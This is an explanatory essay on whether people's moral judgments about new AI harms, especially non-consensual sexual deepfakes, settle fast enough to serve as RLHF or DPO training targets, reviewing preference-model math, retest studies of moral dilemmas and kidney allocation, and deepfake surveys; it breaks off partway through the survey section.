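# Whether moral judgments about new AI harms settle fast enough to guide model training

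## What it means for a moral judgment to settle, and how judgments enter training

AI has made some acts easy that were hardly possible ten years ago, and people have to judge these acts before they have much experience of them. One example is making a sexual image of a real person from an ordinary photograph, which took skill with photo-editing software in 2016 but can now be done on a website. The researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular "nudification" sites with a realistic, AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight of the sites removed clothing and six undressed the figure completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. The only safeguard they found was a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. People commonly call such an image or video a sexual deepfake, whether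 AI made it from nothing or altered a real one. The moral concern is mostly about deepfakes made without the person's consent.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that supply these systems must have adequate technical safeguards, and Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. But developers still have to decide how their models should handle the many requests that are close to what the law prohibits, and requests in countries with no such law, and one way to decide is to ask people.

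A moral judgment, in the sense that matters for training, is a person's verdict, given in answer to a question, that an act is right, wrong or acceptable. By collecting such verdicts, a developer learns, at the least, how those people answered that question in that week. The developer may then train a model towards the verdicts as a fixed target. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, describe this as the standard approach to building AI that follows people's moral views, in which researchers elicit the views once and treat them as static. Whether that is reasonable depends on how long the verdicts last and how long the model trained on them stays in use.

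### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers usually collect moral judgments indirectly, by asking people which of two responses is better. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. Response A declines and response B complies. A paid labeler who thinks making such an image is wrong will presumably pick A.

These comparisons are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects human choices between pairs of responses and trains a separate preference model (called a reward model in much of the literature) to predict them. The preference model gives any response a single numerical score. Third, the language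 model produces many responses, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Much of a labeler's judgment never enters training. Some labelers record how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a bare choice before they fit the preference model. The data then no longer distinguishes a labeler who was appalled from one who was slightly put off. Labelers also work from detailed instructions, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) ask in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* whether professional labelers follow those instructions or their own values, which cannot be determined from their choices alone.

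The usual preference model rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every response a hidden strength, a positive number, and let the chance that people choose A over B be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. To fit the model, the developer finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of labelers prefer the refusal, its best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

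The score r depends only on the request and the response, not on who chose between responses or when. Suppose that 70% of labelers prefer the refusal in January and 64% in June, and that the developer pools equal numbers of labels from both months. The refusal's fitted lead in score will be about 0.71, which corresponds to a share of 67% and matches neither month. Lambert and colleagues (2023) trace the assumption that preferences stay fixed to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where the goal (using as little energy as possible, say) does not change while the machine learns to reach it. Human preferences, they write, "constantly drift". *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to collect new data and retrain the preference model.

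How much a stale score matters depends partly on the last training step, which turns a clear majority among labelers into a nearly uniform habit in the model. The algorithm pushes the language model towards high scores but penalizes it for moving far from its starting point, with the penalty weighted by a constant, β. Lambert derives the ideal result, in which the trained model gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, with β at 0.1, a model that has only the two responses available and starts by refusing half the time would end up refusing in 99.98% of cases if 70% of labelers preferred the refusal, and in 99.7% if 64% did. Real training is messier and stops short of this ideal, but it moves the model in the same direction.

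So a fall from 70% to 64% would barely change the model's behavior, even if the developer retrained it at once. But on the same assumptions, a fall from 55% to 45% would cut the refusal rate from 88% to 12%. An outdated snapshot of public opinion therefore does the most damage where opinion is closely divided, because a modest shift there would reverse what a retrained model usually does.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a separate preference model. The developer adjusts the model so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO aims for the same ideal result as training with a preference model and uses the same undated choices.

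Developers also train models on written rules for how they should behave, such as a model specification or a constitution. In the method that the AI company Anthropic named Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. A model also replaces the human labeler, choosing whichever of two responses better fits a principle from the list, and RLHF then proceeds as before. One reason to use a model is that it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. A written rule has a version and a date, and its owner can amend it without hiring anyone, but the amendment doesn't change a model already trained on the old wording.

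### What "unstable" can mean

People who say that moral judgments are unstable may have any of three things in mind, and a developer should respond differently to each.

A person's answers may vary even when their view doesn't. Someone who is tired, distracted or torn between two close options may answer "wrong" on Monday and "acceptable" on Thursday without changing their mind. This variation is noise, and the developer wants to average it out.

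The person's view may also really change, because they have learned something, thought about it longer, or met somebody the act had hurt. If the change lasts and keeps its direction, it is drift. Averaging the earlier and later judgments would then be a mistake, because the average may describe a view the person never held.

The share of the public that holds a view may also drift, but this is only loosely connected to change in individuals. Many people can change their minds in opposite directions while the share stays the same. Over decades, the share can also move without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger ones grow up.

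If 700 of 1,000 people condemn an act, and 140 of the 1,000 switch sides when asked again a week later, the reversal rate is 14%. That is within the range of 6 to 20% that Keswani and colleagues measured for repeated moral dilemmas. But we can't tell from this rate how the public's overall judgment changed, because it doesn't show how many people switched in each direction.

| What happened in the second week | Stopped condemning | Started condemning | Reversal rate | Share condemning |
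|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal movement both ways | 70 | 70 | 14% | 70% |
| More people left than joined | 100 | 40 | 14% | 64% |
| 28% of people guessed | 98 | 42 | 14% | 64.4% |

When 70 people stop condemning and 70 start, the share who condemn stays at 70%. This doesn't affect a developer who wants a model to follow the majority, but it matters to one who wants the model to follow each user's own view, because 140 users have changed theirs. When 100 stop condemning and 40 start, the share falls to 64%, though the number of reversals is still 140.

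In the last row, nobody's view changes, but in the second week 280 of the 1,000 people are too bored to read the question and answer at random. Of the 700 who had condemned the act, 196 guess, and half of those, 98, no longer condemn it. Of the other 300, 84 guess, and 42 of them now condemn it. The share drops to 64.4%, which an ordinary survey could not distinguish from the 64% in the row above. A fall in the share therefore does not by itself prove drift. Guessing always moves the share towards one half, so a movement away from one half must have another explanation. To tell whether guessing caused a movement towards one half, the developer needs questions that catch inattentive people, or a third round of asking, since people who guessed will return to their old answers once rested and people who changed their minds will not.

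A small study of chatbot users gives a real example of ratings moving mostly in one direction. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate a chatbot's answers immediately and again about 44 hours later, by which time some had acted on the advice. They rated qualities such as trust and relevance, and did not make moral judgments. Of the 71 answers that people rated twice, 40 got a different rating for trust, and 32 of those 40 changes were downward. Random noise would have produced about as many increases as decreases. The evidence is still thin, because there were only eight people and trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change, and only just (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

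Even with careful repetition, choices alone may not show which kind of change took place. Keswani's team asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired and putting in less effort, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices fit either explanation, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

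Common practice tends to treat change as a fault. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", labels that change over time, as a source of error in preference data, separate from label noise. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it. That seems right for judgments of grammar or length, since a labeler who has slowly become lenient about sloppy prose needs correcting. For a new kind of moral question, the same remedy is risky, because calibrating labelers to the first week's standard will also remove whatever they have learned since.

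### How fast is fast enough

For a developer's purposes, a moral judgment settles fast enough if it does not change while the developer relies on it. That period has two parts.

The first interval runs from collecting the judgments to releasing the model. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data company as weekly deliveries over six weeks, so the earliest labels are about five weeks older than the latest. Before collection starts, the buyer and the data company agree on the labelers' instructions, and in fields where demand is high the buyer has to book the work weeks ahead. Training and testing follow collection. Some developers repeat the process several times, as Meta did when it collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. The developer can at least detect drift during this interval by putting a sample of the old questions to people again shortly before release.

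The second interval runs from a model's release to its replacement. During this time the model keeps acting on the snapshot, even though public judgment may have changed. The interval can also outlast the model. Lambert and colleagues point out that a company may keep its preference model private and reuse it to train the next language model. The new model's release date is then a poor guide to the age of the judgments used to train it.

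Here, a public judgment counts as settled if it shows no drift for longer than it takes to train, use and replace a model. The standard therefore depends on the industry's pace. For a model that lasts eighteen months, an opinion that shifts over thirty years is settled, but one that changes with the news each season is not.

"No drift" is a strict standard, and a developer can often use a judgment that doesn't meet it. Suppose a model is released four months after the judgments are collected and replaced twelve months later, while the share of people who condemn some act falls by six points a year. Over those sixteen months the share falls eight points, so the judgment isn't settled, wherever it started. If the share starts at 70%, it ends at 62%, and a model trained to follow the original majority still agrees with the majority. If it starts at 55%, it ends at 47%, and the model condemns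 an act that most people no longer condemn.

A survey's design limits the changes it can detect. If pollsters ask 1,000 people one year and a different 1,000 the next, chance alone can easily make the two shares differ by four points. Asking the same 1,000 people again, with as many reversals as in the example above, reduces this margin to a little over two points and also shows how many people moved in each direction. Most public surveys use separate samples, so a result of no change rules out only shifts in the overall share larger than the margin and doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

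### Settled and correct

A settled judgment may still be mistaken. For centuries, most free people in much of the world accepted slavery, so by the definition above their judgment was fully settled. Lambert recalls the philosopher David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". A record of what people choose can't by itself establish what they ought to choose, however large the sample and however often it is repeated. Lambert also notes that the chosen response in training data is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

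Judgments about new acts may also stay stable only because people lack information. One participant interviewed by Gebreegziabher and colleagues emailed coworkers a chatbot's account of a workplace policy with complete confidence. A coworker then explained that the policy was no longer in force. If someone had asked the participant about the policy twice before the correction, they would have given the same wrong answer both times. Moral judgments depend on factual beliefs in a similar way. Someone who thinks a sexual deepfake does no harm as long as viewers know it is fake may call it acceptable for years, then change their mind as soon as they hear from a person it depicts.

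Developers cannot find out what is right without relying on human judgment at some stage, so it matters whether those judgments settle. How it matters depends on what developers use the judgments for. If a developer treats them as evidence about right and wrong, a change over time is not bad in itself. Later answers deserve more weight if they come from people who know more, and less if they come from people desensitized by repetition. If the developer instead treats them as a kind of mandate, on the ground that a system used by the public should act in ways the public accepts, an old answer loses its authority once public opinion has changed, even if it was the wiser one. The two aims also call for different respondents. To learn whether sexual deepfakes are wrong, a developer benefits most from asking people who know what happens to those depicted, even if there are few of them. To act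 with the public's consent, it needs a recent answer from a representative sample, well informed or not.

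## Asking people the same moral question again within days

A developer needs to know how much people's moral judgments vary when nothing has happened to change them, whether it treats those judgments as evidence or as a mandate. Researchers can measure this by asking the same people the same question again within days. Most people learn nothing new about the subject in that time, so a changed answer is more likely to be noise than a change of view. The main studies used invented emergencies and hospital cases, so their results may not fully apply to acts that AI has made possible.

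### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked a nearly all-British sample to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by causing another person's death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they judged the same cases again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize.

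Of the 461 people who started, 288 came back and passed the attention checks in both rounds. The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 means that the first rating predicts the second perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. People changed their rating in 49% of cases. In 14% of cases they reversed their judgment from "should" to "should not" or the other way, moving an average of 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. In another 11% of cases they moved to or from "Neither".

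| What the character could do | Correlation | Any change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Make noises that draw a shark from five swimmers to one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
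| Kill a patient and give the organs to five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |

The organ case had the fewest changes of any kind, but its correlation was below average. A correlation depends on how much people differ from one another, so it can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, as people probably did here. The reversal rate is therefore more useful to a developer.

Few participants were simply careless. Of their six judgments, 46% of participants reversed none, 33% reversed one, and 21% reversed two or more. Because more than half the participants contributed to this variation, a developer couldn't get rid of it by dismissing a handful of bad labelers.

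### Whether people had reasons for changing

A reversal isn't a problem if the person thought again and found a good reason for it. To test whether this explained the reversals, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round about a week later. They argued that someone who changes their mind for a reason will generally keep the new view. But the odds of reversing a judgment in the second week were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it in the first.

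Two other results supported the same conclusion. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted, if at all, who changed their answers. The 16% of participants who said that thinking about the cases or discussing them had changed their mind at least once made 19% of the first week's reversals, only slightly more than their share of the group.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the first week's changes generally did not persist, which is stronger than their figures warrant. About 12% of all judgments reversed in the second week. Combined with the fivefold odds of reversing again, this implies that roughly a third of the people who had reversed a judgment switched back, while about 9% of the others reversed theirs. (This is rough because the odds come from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between people and cases.) If answers varied purely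 at random around fixed views, a third answer would match the first as often as the second. Slightly fewer than half would then switch back, since some would choose "Neither". If every change had lasted, hardly anybody would have switched back. The estimated one-third is closer to what random variation would produce, but some of the changes may well have lasted.

Rehren (2020) made a related concession in an earlier master's thesis on the same data, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*. The test could have supported the idea that people change their minds for reasons, but it can't refute that idea, because people might change their judgment for one reason in the first week, think further, and change it again for another reason in the second.

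Judgments also showed a slight sign of settling. Among the 241 people who took part in all three rounds, the correlation rose from 0.67 in the first interval to 0.74 in the second, and reversals fell from 14% to 12%. People may have been making up their minds, or they may just have remembered their earlier answers.

### A week compared with two and a half years

Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be hard, but the available comparisons don't show that people waver over them more than over other moral questions. These comparisons are less exact than they look. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues gave 122 adults five such dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart, and also found a correlation of 0.66. But they correlated each person's average over all five answers, which cancels some of the noise, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated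 a correlation for each dilemma separately. The matching figures are largely a coincidence, and single answers in the earlier study were probably less stable than 0.66 suggests.

Other researchers have retested people on questionnaires about general moral statements, for example that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person can do. When people took the widely used Moral Foundations Questionnaire twice, about a month apart, correlations between the two rounds ran from 0.68 to 0.82 in one sample and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. The correlations for the dilemmas fall in the middle of the combined range.

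Answers from 127 people who completed that questionnaire three times over several years are more informative about drift. Rehren reanalyzed these answers and counted reversals the same way as for the dilemmas.

| Questions | Gap between answers | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six dilemmas | About a week | 14% |
| Six dilemmas | The following week | 12% |
| Moral statements | About two and a half years | 16% |
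| Moral statements | The following year | 13% |

If people's moral views drifted steadily, far more of them should have reversed in two and a half years than in a week. The rates are nearly equal, so most of the reversals over the longer period were probably noise that a retest within days would also have found. This fits Luttrell and Togans's point in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (2020) that attitudes people regard as moral tend to survive a direct challenge. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed and nobody retested the same 127 people after a week. Rehren also saw no sign that the panel's organizers had screened out careless respondents, who would have added reversals. Even with these weaknesses, the similar rates make much drift seem unlikely.

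A group's overall answer can hold steady even through a major event. *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* compared answers to sacrificial dilemmas from before the pandemic with answers from April and September 2020, when governments worldwide were urging people to help save lives. Individuals' answers varied, but the share in favor of sacrificing one person to save more did not change.

### Who should get the kidney

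In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Labelers also usually choose between two options. Participants made 60 such choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first analysis and 52 in the second.

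In the larger group, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three repeated comparisons that almost everybody agreed on, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three that divided people. Haste doesn't seem to explain the difference, because on one of the divisive comparisons people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). Slips of the mouse don't explain it either, because participants were asked to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

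Keswani and colleagues then repeated the exercise with many more people. Each session lasted about 22 minutes and contained 60 comparisons. Eight facts described each patient:

- number of dependents
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- hours of work a week after the transplant
- drinks a day before diagnosis
- past serious crimes
- weight
- risk of rejecting the organ

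Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. In the easiest, seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other, while in the hardest the facts split four against four. For example, one patient had waited longer, would work more and had no criminal record, while the other had more dependents, would gain five more years of life and didn't drink.

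The researchers measured how steady a person was on a repeated comparison with what they call response stability:

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent option / times the comparison appeared

Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten scores 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone tossing a coin will usually score higher, because whichever patient they pick more often counts as their choice. When a question appears six to ten times, guessing gives an average score of about 62 to 66%.

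Keswani's team reports that participants departed from their more frequent choice 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. This rate differs from the reversal rate for the dilemmas. Someone who chooses A nine times out of ten departs from their usual choice 10% of the time, but two of those ten answers picked at random have a 20% chance of disagreeing. Two answers can therefore differ up to twice as often as the reported rate suggests, and a developer that asks each question only once should bear the higher figure in mind.

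### Why hard choices vary more

To find out how difficult a comparison was for someone, Keswani's team estimated from the person's other choices how much weight they gave each fact. Adding up the weighted facts gives each patient a score, and the comparison is difficult if the two scores are close. People's answers were clearly less stable on comparisons that were difficult for them. Answers were also less stable if people relied on many facts, and slightly less so if they took longer to answer.

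Keswani and colleagues take these links as a sign that the instability is more than random noise, since it varies with how people deliberate. The link with difficulty doesn't establish that. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a patient whose score is higher by 3 is chosen 95% of the time, and one whose score is higher by 0.2 only 55% of the time. People with fixed weights and a constant amount of randomness would therefore change their answers most often on close comparisons. A developer can use difficulty to predict where answers will be noisy, but it is little evidence of whether anyone's view has changed.

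Close comparisons reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two considerations, but single answers to them are the least reliable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for training. A developer that drops these comparisons to get cleaner data loses the information it most needs.

### Whether people's way of deciding changed

Repeated questions cover only six comparisons. To look for broader change, Keswani's team fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from different sessions choose between the patients in 10,000 random comparisons and measured how far the models agreed beyond chance:

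model stability = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance) / (1 - agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew. Noise shouldn't depend on the length of the gap, so this is some evidence that people's way of deciding changed. But the correlation was only -0.12, so the length of the gap accounts for very little of the variation.

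Low model stability is also partly a product of the method, because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's reasoning exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated participants agreed on only about 89% of comparisons, compared with about 80% for the real participants in their larger group. More than half of the apparent disagreement would therefore probably have been there even if nobody had changed.

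The researchers were surprised that two models of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of two different people. This result also calls for caution, because each model in the same-person comparison drew on a single session, while each model in the different-person comparison drew on all of a person's sessions and was therefore more exact. A fair comparison would probably show a larger gap.

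Keswani's team split their 404 participants into four groups by whether each person scored above or below the median on response stability and on model stability.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Began with more facts, then narrowed them down in the same way |
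| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout and changed little |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing the weight they gave them |

The researchers split people into groups by adding up each person's model stability over every pair of consecutive sessions. Someone who attended three sessions therefore has two terms in the sum, while someone who attended five has four. Unless the researchers corrected for this, some people may have ended up in the less stable groups only because they attended fewer sessions.

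### Whether a model's errors grow with time

For each participant, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of the person's answers and tested how well it predicted the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The gap was then only five points, but the pooled model made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

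A model can have a high error rate without going out of date, since a person who answers at random is hard to predict from the start. To test directly whether models go out of date, the team trained a network on one session's answers and used it to predict the person's answers in all later sessions, ten comparisons at a time. The error should be as high right after training as it is several sessions later if people merely answer noisily, but it should climb if they move away from the views the network learned.

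For the least stable group, the error rose after training on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the rise after the second just missed statistical significance. The effect was modest. The team's regression implies that, for a network trained on the first session, the error for this group rose by about four percentage points between the first ten and the last ten of the next 240 comparisons, compared with about two points for the most stable group. The pattern was less regular with another type of neural network, where the error after training on the second session rose faster for the most stable people than for the least stable.

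A rising error could also mean that people grew tired and answered more and more at random. The regression gives some reason to doubt this. For the least stable group, a network trained on the fourth session had an error of about 25% on the next ten comparisons, compared with 27% for one trained on the first session. Growing fatigue should have made the later figure higher. But that figure includes only people who stayed for the fifth session, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

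The test also cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of practice, since participants had judged hundreds of kidney patients by the end. In the same way, a labeler who works through hundreds of similar requests in a week may shift their standard because of the work itself, regardless of what the public thinks.

### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Even if some of these changes were real, a developer would still have to decide which ones a model should follow. Keswani and colleagues think a model should follow legitimate changes, as when someone's judgment matures through experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, which come from things like fatigue and wandering attention. So their question of whether to follow the earlier or the later preference has no general answer, and formal methods for choosing between the two need some account of why the person changed.

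It is unclear why some people came to rely on fewer facts while others kept using many. The second group may not have formed their views yet, in which case the developer should keep asking and use the later answers. Or they may have thought that a decision about someone's life calls for weighing everything afresh each time. In that case, the developer could use their present answers, and Keswani's team suggests also showing them where they had contradicted themselves.

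Boerstler and colleagues add that people's answers can change even when their views don't. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without being inconsistent. A developer that wants to detect this has to let people say they have no preference, because a forced choice hides it. The researchers also note that the patients themselves care a great deal about who is chosen, so a system that learned to choose between them at random would still need a justification.

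In all of these cases the recorded data is a list of As and Bs with dates. Suppose one participant stops considering criminal records because they now think past crimes shouldn't affect medical care, and another stops because reading eight facts has become a chore. Their choices could be identical in every session. More sessions might not tell the two apart, since boredom can last as long as a conviction. Yet giving recent choices more weight in training would help a model match the views of the participant who had a change of mind, while making it less accurate about the bored one.

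Asking people for their reasons is the obvious solution, but it has to be done at the right time. Keswani's team asked participants to describe their strategy and rank the eight facts only once, at the end of the fifth session, so there is no record of what they were thinking at the start. Participants' answers also didn't fully match their choices. Those with the most stable choices showed the largest gap between the facts they rated as important and the facts their choices depended on, apparently because they named more considerations than they used.

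The cases on which a person's judgment changed sometimes suggest why it changed. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated how well AI-made images represented a community, then rated some of them again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers found that the images with different ratings weren't ambiguous. The rater seemed to have become more sensitive to errors of representation, which the researchers interpreted as learning. This is only an illustration because it involves a single rater.

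### From hospital cases to AI harms

Participants in these studies did not judge acts that AI had made possible, and their answers did not affect who received a kidney. People might take more care over real decisions and so answer more consistently. Research on real chatbot use gives little support for this, at least when people are choosing which of two responses they prefer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the remaining answers may have changed to "about the same", which was also an option. Developers who record only which response people preferred discard the strength of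 the preference, which is the best available sign of whether it will last.

Judgments about new acts may also be less stable than judgments about old ones. People have heard arguments about killing and saving lives since childhood, but many have never thought about an AI-made voice message from a dead relative. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people who face an unfamiliar question often form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and may form a different one next time. Sometimes they have no view and answer only because the task requires it. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A person could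 reasonably call that answer balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which description comes to mind first.

Ghafouri's team also found that, in a dataset of harm ratings called PluriHarms, people who scored similar prompts inconsistently rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than more consistent raters did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters are generally more lenient, collecting more labels won't make the noise cancel out.

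The rating scale may partly explain why inconsistent raters give lower harm scores. Someone who rates everything close to 100 can't vary much, and someone who guesses will average about 50, which looks lenient if most prompts are harmful. So the finding doesn't establish that inconsistent raters are morally more permissive. It still matters to developers, because these raters lower the average harm score whatever the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them or giving their ratings less weight would produce a better model.

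Dropout limits what these studies can show about labelers in general. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and only 132 completed all five. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept 288 of 461 participants for two rounds and 241 for three. People who return on time and read the instructions are probably more consistent than those who don't, so the studies may understate how often ordinary online workers change their answers. Professional labelers could be more or less consistent, and the kidney researchers acknowledge that doctors and patients might answer differently.

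The most important limit of these studies is the short time they cover. In the kidney study, about 92 hours on average separated the start of the first session from the end of the third, and those who completed all five took about 201 hours, or a little over eight days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's three rounds spanned about two weeks. Between sessions, there was no scandal or change in the law that would bear on who should get a kidney. Such events might change people's judgments about AI harms over the life of a model, and a retest within days can't detect their effect.

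The retests provide an estimate of how much answers change when nothing has happened in between. This depends heavily on how much people agree with each other. Participants hardly ever changed their answers on kidney comparisons where more than 99% of choices went the same way, but often did on comparisons that split the group. A developer can therefore expect steady answers about making a nude image of a colleague, if nearly everyone condemns it, and much less steady answers about a borderline case such as an obviously satirical image of a politician. If a survey asked the same people again a year later and 14% had reversed their judgment of the satirical image, that alone would not be evidence of drift. The reversal rate would have to be well above the rate in a one-week retest of the same question, or the reversals would have to run mostly in one direction, by more than chance could explain.

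## Surveys on sexual deepfakes, 2021 to 2026

Retesting people within days measures the noise in their answers, but detecting drift requires repeating the survey months or years later, and nobody appears to have done this for sexual deepfakes. Since 2021 researchers have run at least six separate surveys and experiments, each with new respondents and new questions. These can't reveal drift, but they show which details of a case change people's verdicts.

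### Six surveys in order of date

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos of people who had not consented. Participants considered the sexual videos extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for their makers. Labeling a video as fictional made nonsexual deepfakes seem much less wrong but had no such effect for sexual ones. Participants also objected far more to nonsexual deepfakes that were defamatory, such as one showing the person using illegal drugs, than to those with harmless content.

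Labeling sexual deepfakes as fake did not soften people's judgment of them, so the objection doesn't rest mainly on the risk that viewers will take the images for real. A developer therefore can't expect an "AI-generated" label to make them acceptable. In a follow-up study, participants judged making and spreading a sexual deepfake to be as harmful as spreading a real sexual image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

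*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey. In May and June 2023, the polling firm YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries, with at least 1,600 in each. Only 28% knew even a little about "deepfake pornography", so YouGov first explained that AI could swap the faces of pornographic actors with other people's, then asked whether various acts should be a crime. Answers were scored from -2 (a firm no) to 2 (a firm yes), with 0 for unsure.

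Viewing a sexual deepfake got the lowest average score of all the acts. Sharing one of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one. Paying someone to make a deepfake scored 0.33 points higher than making it oneself. The researchers suggest this may be because respondents took the extra effort as a sign of malice. Respondents judged real images more harshly than fake ones. Secretly filming or photographing someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of them, and posting a real image scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake.

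These scores measure support for criminal law, which is not quite the same as moral judgment. Someone may find watching a sexual deepfake disgusting and still not want the police to investigate people for watching. Another question, closer to a moral judgment, asked whether people agreed that others "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a digitally altered video of them without permission. In every country, at least half the respondents chose "Strongly disagree", the most extreme of seven answers. Most respondents had known little or nothing about the technology a few minutes earlier, so people can agree closely about an act that is new to them.

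*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 315 Americans. Each respondent read three of 18 hypothetical scenarios in which an intimate partner or a stranger secretly uses AI to make a video of the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. The maker's purpose is entertainment, sexual pleasure or harm. Respondents rated five acts from "Totally unacceptable" to "Totally acceptable". In the median scenario, 90% called it unacceptable to make the video, and about 94% called it unacceptable to share it, whether privately or publicly. Only 53% called it unacceptable to seek the video out, for example by searching for it online.

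These figures cover all 18 scenarios, including the ones about sport, so they understate the opposition to sexual deepfakes. Respondents were most lenient about a partner who makes the video for sexual pleasure, out of the six sexual scenarios, and 82% still called that unacceptable. Each of the 315 respondents read three scenarios, so only about 52 judged each one, and the 82% could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

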